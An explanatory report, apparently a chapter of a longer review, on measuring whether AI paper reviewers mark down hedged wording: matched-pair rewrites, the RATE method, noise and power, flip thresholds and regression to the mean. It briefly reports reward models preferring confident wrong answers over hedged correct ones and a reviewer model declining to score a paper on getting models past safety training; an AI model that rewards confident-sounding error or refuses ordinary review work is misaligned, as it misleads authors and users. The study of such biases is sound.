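Reading the rewrites reveals things that the automatic checks miss. Macharla Vasu and colleagues published rewrites of three passages from their own paper. As discussed earlier, some of the hedges fall on plain reports, as when "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess". Other changes alter the content more directly:

| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
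| The setup depends on "two central properties" | Hedged: it "appears to rest on two properties" | "Central" has gone |
| Studying style is hard "as" papers also differ in content | Hedged: "in part because" they do | There are now other, unnamed reasons |
| Rewrites "should preserve" the content | Hedged: they should do so "as far as possible" | The requirement is weaker |
| Rewrites "should preserve" the content | Confident: the rewrite "preserves" it | A requirement has become a finding |

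The last change is arguably the most serious. In the confident version, a requirement that the researchers had set but still needed to test reads as though the rewrites had already met it. A reviewer who preferred this version might be responding to the stronger claim as well as the surer tone. Problems like this can affect both versions in a matched pair.

The results passage also has hedges on observed numbers. The researchers counted how often changing a paper's wording moved the AI reviewer's score across the acceptance threshold in each direction, and found the counts "largely balanced" for native and non-native writing. In the hedged version, the counts "appear to be largely balanced", which "would seem consistent with" no preference. The first phrase hedges a simple comparison of percentages, and the second hedges an inference. Claude left the percentages themselves unchanged in this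 passage.

Three passages from one paper cannot show how common these problems are among the 504 rewritten submissions, but judging by the hedge counts, misplaced hedges are probably not rare. At the average rates, an 8,000-word paper would have about 12 hedges in the original and 109 in the hedged version. Most machine learning papers consist largely of descriptions of methods and results, so Claude is unlikely to have found nearly a hundred more inferences to hedge. Authors in the disciplines Hyland studied hedge about as often as the hedged versions do, but they choose which claims to hedge.

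Part of any drop in score could therefore come from these odd sentences rather than from caution about inferences. The version hedged by a program does not rule this out, because the program did not sort sentences by type either.

The experiment is still good evidence that wording affects scores even when the reported data stay the same. It is weaker evidence about authors who hedge only where their evidence calls for it, because they would use far fewer hedges than the rewritten papers contain and would not hedge their own procedures.

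A better test would first label each sentence as an inference or a report. One version would hedge only the inferences, and another would add the same number of hedges to the reports. If scores fell just as far when only the inferences were hedged, odd descriptions of methods could not explain the drop. Neither of the 2026 tests did this.

### Correcting for the effects of rewriting

A rewriting model also makes changes that nobody requested. It may fix typos, smooth out awkward sentences or make the prose blander, and any of these could affect the score. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, one reviewer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored even the confident rewrites about half a point below the originals, possibly because Claude had deleted references to the appendix that the originals presumably kept. Comparing a hedged rewrite with the original would mix such effects with the effect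 of hedging.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) correct for this problem in *RATE* by rewriting the text a second time to reverse the requested change, then comparing the two rewrites. They studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, but the method works for any system that scores text.

Let R(y) be the score of a paper y. Let Re(y, 1) be the result of asking a model to rewrite y with hedged wording, and Re(y, 0) the result of asking for firm wording. The goal is to estimate the average of R(hedged) − R(firm) across papers, where the two versions of each paper differ in nothing else. For a paper that starts out firmly worded, there are two possible estimates:

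- Single rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)
- Double rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

For a paper that starts out hedged, the model first makes it firm and then hedges it again, so the double-rewrite estimate is R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) averages the double-rewrite differences over all the papers.

Some invented scores show why this helps. Suppose that hedging truly lowers a paper's score by 0.5, and that the model also tidies the prose whenever it rewrites, which raises the score by 0.2:

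| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, firmly worded | 6.0 |
| Hedged rewrite | 5.7 |
| Hedged rewrite, made firm again | 6.2 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 5.7 − 6.0 = −0.3, which understates the penalty because the rewrite's tidier prose offsets part of it. The double-rewrite estimate is 5.7 − 6.2 = −0.5, which is correct because both versions have tidy prose and its effect cancels.

Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring how much a reward model's scores for film reviews depended on whether a review began with a vowel. They could be fairly sure that this should make almost no difference. They then added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review, full of typos, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the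 score stayed at −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points (−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0). Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero (−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0). Across the full set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

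They also applied RATE to several leading reward models. Simply comparing existing texts gave much larger effects for length and complexity than RATE did. Kousha and Thelwall studied length and complexity, among other features, in abstracts scored by ChatGPT. Some of the apparent preference for long or complex abstracts might also disappear in a controlled test.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the model's unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that those changes raise or lower the score by an amount that does not depend on the wording being tested. They present these assumptions as sufficient, so the method may still work when they do not hold.

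The first assumption also means that a second rewrite should not add more side effects. This is plausible for typo correction, since a model that has fixed the typos once has nothing left to fix. It may not hold for general polishing. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly improve the presentation of papers, the second round still raised average scores. If unrequested changes build up in the same way, a paper rewritten twice will differ from one rewritten once in more than its hedging.

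Neither 2026 test used double rewriting, but both included a comparison with a similar advantage. A model rewrote each original once in each direction, and the two versions were compared, which in the same notation is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). Both versions have been rewritten exactly once, so changes common to both directions cancel and none accumulate over repeated rewrites. However, a model asked to make an already firm paper firmer may make it overclaim, as happened when "should preserve" became "preserves".

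Neither approach removes changes that occur in only one direction, and hedging seems prone to these. The hedged versions shared fewer sentences with the originals than the confident versions did, and their AlignScores were lower even without the listed words. A model drops "central" or writes "attempt to assess" when told to sound unsure, so the confident version has no matching change to cancel it. To find such changes, someone who knows the field would have to compare a sample of the pairs sentence by sentence, preferably before any AI reviewer scores them.

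## Running the reviewers and analysing the paired scores

The tester sends each version in a matched pair to the AI reviewer separately, then compares the scores. Asking the model to compare the two versions directly would be simpler, but their order could affect its choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger LLM judges had less of this position bias but still had some. A model shown both versions could also see that only the wording differed, which a real reviewer would never know.

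The reviewer should have no information about which version it is scoring or whether the text is a rewrite. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges graded answers from 0 to 5 with no history, with a note that the answer was a revision, or with a note that also gave an earlier score. The earlier score was random, and the paper concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. Li and colleagues did not tell their reviewers how a paper had been rewritten or by which model, and they left web search off so that a reviewer could not look up the original. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used only models with a knowledge cutoff before 2026, so none could have learned ICLR's decisions on the papers.

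The tester should use several reviewer models, because a quirk of a single model could be mistaken for a property of AI reviewing in general. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used six, and Li and colleagues used five. Asking one model many times is a poor substitute, because Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated. The tester should also keep each model's version fixed until all the reviews are in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge can change how severely texts are scored, how they are ranked and how finely they are distinguished.

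Some reviews fail. Li and colleagues planned 42,480 reviews and obtained 42,396 valid ones. Of the 84 missing, 26 involved one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, and one paper on getting models to ignore their safety training. That paper quotes harmful requests, which may have triggered the reviewer's safeguards. When a review of one version is missing, the tester has to leave out the matching review of the other version too, or the two averages will cover different papers.

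### How much scores vary by chance

An AI reviewer can score the same text differently each time because its output is partly random. To measure this variation, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review 10 papers 10 times. They calculated the standard deviation within papers, which is roughly how far a single score falls from its paper's average.

This noise determines how many papers a test needs. If one review has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two reviews has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because both scores vary. That is 0.68 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.75 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a one-point gap on a single paper means very little, especially with Gemini. Averaging over many papers reduces the noise. To detect an average difference of δ points, a tester needs about this many papers:

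n = 7.85 × 2σ² / δ²

The constant gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Applying the formula to the measured noise gives:

| Reviewer | Standard deviation of one review | Papers needed to detect 0.2 points | Papers needed to detect 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 90 | 360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 90 | 380 |
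| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 90 | 380 |
| Gemma3 | 0.52 | 110 | 420 |
| GLM4.7 | 0.85 | 280 | 1,130 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 600 | 2,410 |

These are minimums, because they assume that hedging moves every paper's score by the same amount. They are also rough, since ten papers may not represent the rest. The 504 papers in the experiment were enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points with the four steadier models, but not quite enough to detect 0.2 points with Gemini. A null result from Gemini would therefore have been weak evidence that it had no bias.

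Reviewing each version several times also reduces the number of papers needed. With three reviews of each version, a test of Gemini would need about 200 papers instead of 600. Li and colleagues paid about 20 cents for each review and five dollars for each rewrite, so an extra matched pair, which takes two rewrites, cost about as much as 50 reviews.

Even so, they mostly used one review per version. To check whether that was enough, they had GPT-5 mini review the same PDFs three times. Using the mean of three reviews changed their 12 average effects by 0.04 points on average, and always by less than 0.1. This suggests that one review per version is enough for averages over 120 papers, at least with that reviewer, but it doesn't show that one is enough for a single paper. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that the overall match between AI and human scores hardly changed from run to run, but scores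 for individual papers were too unstable to rely on. Li and colleagues also found that their reviewers barely agreed on which papers' scores changed most after rewriting.

A tester who repeats reviews should first average them within each paper. Treating five reviews of 100 pairs as 500 independent results would make the estimate look more precise than it is, a mistake that *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, is designed to prevent. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

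### Measuring the difference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer scores both versions of 100 papers. The confident version scores one point higher on 30 papers and one point lower on 10, and the other 60 tie. The tester could summarise this in several ways:

- mean difference: the average of the confident score minus the hedged score, here (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2 points
- share of papers favouring each version: 30% confident and 10% hedged, with 60% tied
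- preference ratio: the first share divided by the second, here 3
- sign test: the chance that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, here p = 0.002 (the test ignores ties)
- bootstrap interval: a range of plausible values for the mean difference, here about 0.08 to 0.32 points

To compute a bootstrap interval, the tester draws 100 papers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions.

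Each of these figures can mislead if reported alone. In the table below, "higher" and "lower" refer to the confident version's score, and the numbers are again invented.

| Result for 100 papers | Mean difference | Preference ratio | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 one point higher, 10 one point lower | 0.2 | 3 | p = 0.002 |
| 3 one point higher, 1 one point lower | 0.02 | 3 | p = 0.63 |
| 4 five points higher, none lower | 0.2 | undefined | p = 0.13 |
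| 30 one point higher, 10 three points lower | 0 | 3 | p = 0.002 |

A preference ratio of 3 may be based on only four papers, and a mean difference of 0.2 may come from four papers with very large score gaps, perhaps because the rewriting model garbled their hedged versions. The ratio, the shares and the sign test all ignore the size of each difference, so they can show a preference for the confident version even when the mean difference is zero. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked for extreme scores and found that 85% of their confident and hedged pairs differed by at most one point.

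The p-value also depends on the number of papers. With a thousand papers in the same proportions, it would be far smaller, even though the bias, as measured by the mean difference and ratio, would be the same. Testing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester ran independent tests on six unbiased reviewers, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26%. *evalci* adjusts the p-values for this. Li and colleagues did not, and instead looked for effects that were consistent across reviewers, rewriting models and prompts.

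Noise makes preference ratios hard to compare between models. Suppose hedging lowered every paper's score by 0.2 points. Ignoring rounding, the ratio would be about 1.6 with GPT-5.5's level of noise but only 1.2 with Gemini's, so a lower ratio for Gemini would not show that it was less biased. Noise makes the mean difference less precise but does not systematically shrink it.

The average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, is not a good measure of bias either. Gemini's scores for native and non-native versions differed by 1.20 points on average, and its scores for confident and hedged versions by 1.23. Nearly all of these differences were noise, and only the confident and hedged scores tended to differ in one direction.

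Pairing makes such small effects measurable. In the first invented example, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error of their mean is 0.60 / √100 = 0.06. If the tester had instead given the reviewer 100 confident papers and 100 different hedged ones, and the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be √(1.5²/100 + 1.5²/100) = 0.21, which is larger than the effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason, calling the gain in precision "free".

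### Decision flips and the acceptance threshold

A decision flip occurs when one version of a paper scores above the acceptance threshold and the other below it. Flips show what a bias could mean for authors, but the number of flips depends heavily on the threshold.

Suppose that the 30 papers favouring the confident version consist of 20 that score 5 when confident and 4 when hedged, and 10 that score 8 and 7. Of the 10 papers favouring the hedged version, five score 4 when confident and 5 when hedged, and five score 7 and 8. The same scores then give:

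| Threshold | Only the confident version accepted | Only the hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 5 |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 4.5, so a rating of 5, which their rubric calls "borderline / weak accept", counts as acceptance. Li and colleagues counted only ratings of 6 or higher as acceptance. Flip rates from the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

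A single threshold also affects reviewers unequally, because they use the scale differently. On the 504 original papers, the average rating ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. With a threshold of 4.5, Qwen3 VL accepts almost every paper, so its decisions rarely flip even if it consistently rates one kind of wording higher.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a similar problem when GPT-4o-mini rated papers from their abstracts. With a fixed threshold of 6, the model's accept-or-reject decisions agreed with the real ones barely more than chance would predict (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a threshold that rejected about the right share of papers, agreement rose to 0.29. Averaging several runs did not help at the fixed threshold, because averaging reduces noise but does not shift the scores as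 a whole. A tester could likewise choose a separate threshold for each reviewer, so that all accept the same share of the original papers.

Noise also causes flips. For 11.1% of papers, Gemini accepted only the native version, and for 10.9% it accepted only the non-native version. More than a fifth of its decisions flipped even though they didn't clearly favour either version. To detect bias, the tester has to compare the number of flips in each direction.

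### Regression to the mean

Grouping papers by their first score can distort the comparison between a rewrite and the original, because of regression to the mean. A paper can get a very low score because it is weak, because that review happened to be harsh, or both. A second review is unlikely to be as harsh, so papers that first scored very low tend to score higher the next time, even if nobody changes a word. Similarly, papers that first scored very high tend to score lower.

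For example, if a reviewer's average score is 6 and the correlation between its first and second scores for the same papers is 0.5, the second score will tend to be half as far from the average as the first. Papers that first scored 3 will average about 4.5 on a second reading, a gain of 1.5 points that is not caused by the wording.

Li and colleagues' results show this pattern. They grouped papers by the score the reviewer gave the original, then measured how much the score changed for the more cautious and more assertive rewrites. The last column below is the assertive change minus the cautious change.

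| Original's score | Cautious minus original | Assertive minus original | Assertive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +0.69 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 4–5 | −0.24 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| 6–7 | −0.21 | +0.34 | +0.54 |
| 8–10 | −0.76 | −0.23 | +0.53 |

Cautious rewording raised the scores of the lowest-scoring papers by 0.69 points, but assertive rewording raised them by almost the same amount, so the increase alone does not show that caution improves scores. Both kinds of rewrite lowered the scores of the highest-rated papers. Li and colleagues think regression to the mean may be part of the reason. The limits of the scale may also contribute, since a paper near the top has little room to rise.

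Comparing the two rewrites avoids the trap. The original's score enters both changes, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

(assertive − original) − (cautious − original) = assertive − cautious

If the original scored high or low by chance in its first review, that affects both changes equally. In the three higher groups, assertive rewrites scored about half a point above cautious ones. The lowest group shows no such gap, but it contains few papers, so its estimate is much less certain.

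Regression to the mean becomes a problem when the tester selects or groups papers by a noisy score and then uses that same score as the baseline. This would happen, for example, if the tester picked papers whose hedged versions had scored badly and compared those scores with the scores of the confident versions. It is not a problem when the tester compares all the papers with their originals, because lucky and unlucky first scores roughly balance out. If the papers need to be grouped, the tester can review each original twice, using the first score for grouping and the second as the baseline, or group the papers by human ratings.

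Regression to the mean may explain part of a score increase reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025). The researchers selected papers that the model DeepSeek-R1 had scored low, and its scores rose after the papers were revised. Because the selection was based on DeepSeek-R1's own scores, some of that rise would probably have happened without any revision. Two other models also gave the revised papers higher scores, which is harder to attribute to chance. A fourth model, a version of Gemini, had not scored the papers low originally and showed no significant rise.

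### Checking the method against known answers

A tester can check the whole procedure by running it on a case where the right answer is known. One such check is a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses when comparing language models. Here, the tester would have the AI reviewer score the same version of every paper twice, then analyse the two sets of scores as if they came from different versions. The preference ratio should be close to 1. If it isn't, something other than wording is affecting the scores, such as an update to the model between the two sets of reviews.

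In a positive control, the opposite check, the tester deliberately creates a bias to see whether the method finds it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with the native and non-native versions of 126 papers. They told the reviewers to "place substantial weight on the linguistic style and overall presentation" and to treat good writing as a sign of good work, but did not mention native English. The preference ratios below are for native over non-native versions.

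| Reviewer | Ordinary instructions | Told to weigh style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma3 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GLM4.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With the added instruction, the preference for native versions was statistically significant for the first four reviewers, so the method can detect a bias in them when one exists. The exact ratios are less certain. GPT-5.5's ratio of 6.8 comes from about 34 papers that scored higher in the native version and five that scored higher in the non-native one, with the rest tied. With so few untied papers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. GPT-5.5's average scores differed by only 0.3 points, at 3.9 for the native versions and 3.6 for the non-native ones.

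The prompt for this control also left out the usual review criteria, which could have caused the change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with shorter prompts that lacked the style instruction, and the model showed no preference for native writing. At least for Claude, the style instruction must have caused the change.

Qwen3 VL and GLM4.7 showed no clear effect. They may not have followed the instruction, or the test may have been too small to detect their response. By the formula given earlier, 126 papers are enough to reliably detect a shift of about 0.17 points with Qwen3 VL and 0.3 with GLM4.7, so the test could easily have missed smaller shifts. Because this control failed, finding no preference between native and non-native writing in these two models under ordinary instructions is weaker evidence that they have none. The failure does not undermine the preference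 that both models showed for confident over hedged versions of the 504 papers, because the method did detect an effect there.

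## Why models mark hedging down, and whether people do too

All six AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested scored the hedged versions of papers lower than the confident ones, by 0.14 to 0.78 points on average. Li and colleagues likewise found that more cautious rewrites scored lower on average than more assertive ones. Neither experiment shows why. At least four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that researchers can check:

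| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | The penalty appears or grows when developers train a model on people's choices between answers |
| A general habit of LLM judges | Judges also penalise hedging in short answers, job interviews and other texts |
| Imitation of human reviewers | Human reviewers give the same hedged papers lower scores |
| The review prompt | The penalty shrinks when the instructions change |

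These explanations can overlap. Training on human preferences might produce the general tendency, and a model might also treat hedging as evidence of weaker research.

### Training on human preferences

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant partly by asking people which answers they like. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe as typically a language model with a single score in place of its text output. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the raters' choice is:

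P(raters choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This process can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters pick the firmer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The reward model will then score the firmer answer ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2 points higher. In the standard version of the final step, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the firmer answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, so a model that wrote the two answers equally often before this step would write the firmer one 98% of the time afterward.

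Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a preference in four public datasets in which raters chose between answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They did not favour boosters, which were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so they seem to have disliked uncertainty rather than liked certainty.

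A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, and its average score was 4.03 for plain responses, 0.82 for boosted ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The responses were only openings, such as "I think it's", so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would score complete answers.

They also compared chat models with earlier stages of the same model families. The original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they boosted, as did a version of GPT-3 trained only on examples of good answers. The versions trained on human preferences boosted more often than they hedged.

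That is good evidence that preference training changes how models write. It is weaker evidence that raters dislike hedging for its own sake, because the answers they compared also differed in content. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models exam questions, 53% of the boosted answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore also have rejected hedged answers more often. A reward model could learn to penalise hedges whether raters disliked the hedging or the errors.

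More recent reward models have the same problem even when the answer stays fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, with questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. They argue that a capable reward model should rank the possibilities in this order, allowing ties:

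1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models broke this order by preferring wrong answers without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

Length could account for part of the effect, but it is probably not the main reason. The hedged opening is longer, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long answers. However, their test added about 300 words to an answer, whereas the hedge adds fewer than ten.

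*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency and confidence, and that models learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge. If so, this explains how a model writes, but an AI reviewer judges someone else's writing. Developers do not normally build the reward model into the finished chat model, so a dislike of hedging would have to carry over from writing to judging. It might do so through a preference for familiar text, since earlier research cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that LLM judges favour their own outputs. None of these studies measured whether preference training changes the scores a model gives to hedged papers.

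### The same penalty in other kinds of text

If AI reviewers penalise hedging out of a general habit, LLM judges should also penalise it outside peer review. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark called EMBER. It uses the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that Zhou and colleagues found most often in language model output, sampled by frequency. GPT-4o added them to existing answers, and human annotators checked that the results sounded natural.

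EMBER has two tasks. In the first, which has 2,000 items, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and an answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and decides whether the chatbot's answer is correct. In the second, which has 823 items, the judge sees an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response and must pick the correct one. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results so that a preference for one position would not affect them.

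The table gives the share of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted in the first task.

| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points for GPT-4's answers and by 6.6 points for Bing's. It also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers, up from 82.1% to 88.6%, but only because it rejected more hedged answers, whether correct or wrong.

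Boosters also tended to lower acceptance, though usually by less than hedges did. This fits the finding that raters prefer plain text to both hedged and boosted text. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found something similar when they edited the confident versions of papers for three of their reviewers. Adding hedges lowered the scores from all three, but removing boosters clearly changed the scores of only one. It is therefore more accurate to say that models penalise hedging than that they reward confidence.

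In the second task, hedging only the correct response cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Hedging both responses hardly changed either judge's accuracy, so the hedges evidently had not made the responses harder to assess.

Lee and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B compare GPT-4o's responses with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them.

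The penalty is hard to defend as a sensible inference in the first task, because a judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to guess from the wording whether a chatbot is right. However, some of the hedges are extreme, such as a sample answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A judge might reasonably count that as a refusal to answer, which is a different mistake from marking down "suggests" in a research paper.

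Language models also mark down hedging in job interview answers. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score hedged and confident answers to software engineering interview questions. The answers were meant to have equivalent content. On a five-point scale, the hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, and every model scored the hedged answers lower.

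The models' explanations suggest they mistook hedging for a lack of skill. Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. It praised the clarity of the answers in 8 confident interviews and no hedged ones. The models in this study were fairly small, and the researchers warn that leading systems might behave differently.

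Kharchenko and colleagues point out that hedging is useful in scientific writing, whereas job interviewers often hear it as uncertainty. A model that had learned the customs of each setting might therefore penalise hedging in interviews but not in papers. AI reviewers penalise it in both, which suggests a general habit of marking hedging down. But machine learning papers contain far fewer hedges than papers in most other disciplines, so a model could instead be penalising hedging in these papers because it has learned that heavy hedging is unusual in the field. Repeating the test with biology or philosophy papers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

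Newer judges have overcome at least one well-known weakness. Lukassen and colleagues tested nine biases in two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and found that the 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. They did not test hedging. The closest bias they tested was emotional tone, which they also examined in "typed decision models", a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most of these models are adapted language models, so tone can still mislead recent technology badly. The best evidence on hedging in newer judges comes from peer review, where all six automated reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested still preferred the confident versions.

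### Misreading the science or disliking the tone

A judge might mark down a hedged paper because it recognises the caution and counts it against the paper, or because it mistakes the caution for weaker experiments. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, draw a similar distinction between how a judge perceives a text's qualities and how much weight it gives each one. They asked 21 LLM judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, specificity and correctness.

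The judges mostly agreed on the attributes of the answers but weighed them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute (excluding two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers). Agreement was lower on attributes closer to scientific merit: 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer. Hedging could plausibly affect how judges perceive both.

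In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, confident wording raised all six reviewers' scores for soundness, significance and evidence. This suggests that the reviewers misread the science, as the interview judges seem to have misread the candidates' skills. But the reviewers gave all their scores in one response, so a single overall impression could have influenced every score. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute in a separate request. Doing the same with matched papers would show whether a reviewer asked only about the experiments still rates the hedged version lower.

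### Whether people do the same

Lee and colleagues had nine people judge 100 of EMBER's question-answering items, with three people judging each wording. The judges were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and boosted answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. With about 300 verdicts per wording, the test could have missed a difference of several points, but not one as large as Llama 3 8B's. People who have the correct answer in front of them seem able to ignore hedges.

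People give hedges much more weight when they have no other information. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would trust an AI assistant on difficult questions about capital cities, showing them only how its reply began. Participants were willing to rely on about 90% of both the boosted and the plain replies. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They treated a plain statement as a confident one, so an author who hedges stands out even if nobody else uses boosters.

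Their caution was reasonable because the hedge was the only information they had. In a later version of the game, participants saw complete answers and learned after each round whether the assistant had been right. When its hedges matched its errors, they soon learned almost perfectly when to rely on it. Readers can therefore make good use of hedging if authors hedge in the right places.

Trusting a statement is also different from trusting the person who makes it. Koetke and colleagues found that people tend to trust scientists they see as humble, so a hedge might make readers less sure of a result but more inclined to believe its author. However, that finding concerns humility in general, which scientists can show without hedging every sentence.

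Research on wording and human peer reviewers has mostly studied how native the English sounds. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe three such studies:

- Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) ran a controlled experiment with abstracts and found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same science lower in non-native-like English.
- Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that submissions to the journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries had lower priority scores and acceptance rates, even after adjusting for other factors.
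- Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish in a simulated peer review.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of hedging, though the experiment with abstracts is the closest to a matched-pair test. The *Stroke* study compared different papers, so differences in the research could explain part of its result.

The results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that AI reviewers simply copy human ones. If AI reviewers did, they should prefer native-sounding papers, but the study found no significant preference in the overall rating. Four of the six reviewers did give native-sounding papers higher scores for clarity. The comparison is imperfect because both versions in the study were fluent, publishable English, and the human reviewers may have reacted to more obvious differences.

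Models could also have learned preferences that human reviewers act on but don't mention. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected data on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They selected pairs of papers in which one had scored much higher, asked a language model to suggest reasons, and checked how many pairs each reason could explain. The model first suggested conventional virtues such as theoretical rigour. Its later suggestions, which emphasised storytelling and how a paper fits into the wider literature, explained more of the pairs.

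Human reviewers' comments tended to mention the conventional virtues, and how often they did so correlated with how often the model did (0.49). The correlation was −0.14 for the storytelling reasons that best explained the scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward good storytelling without saying so. A model trained on published reviews and scores could learn that preference.

This doesn't show whether reviewers also penalise hedging. The model read GPT-4o's summaries rather than the original papers, and the summaries lost much of the original wording. Papers with better stories may also contain better research, and the same confound makes a simple correlation between hedges and scores hard to interpret.

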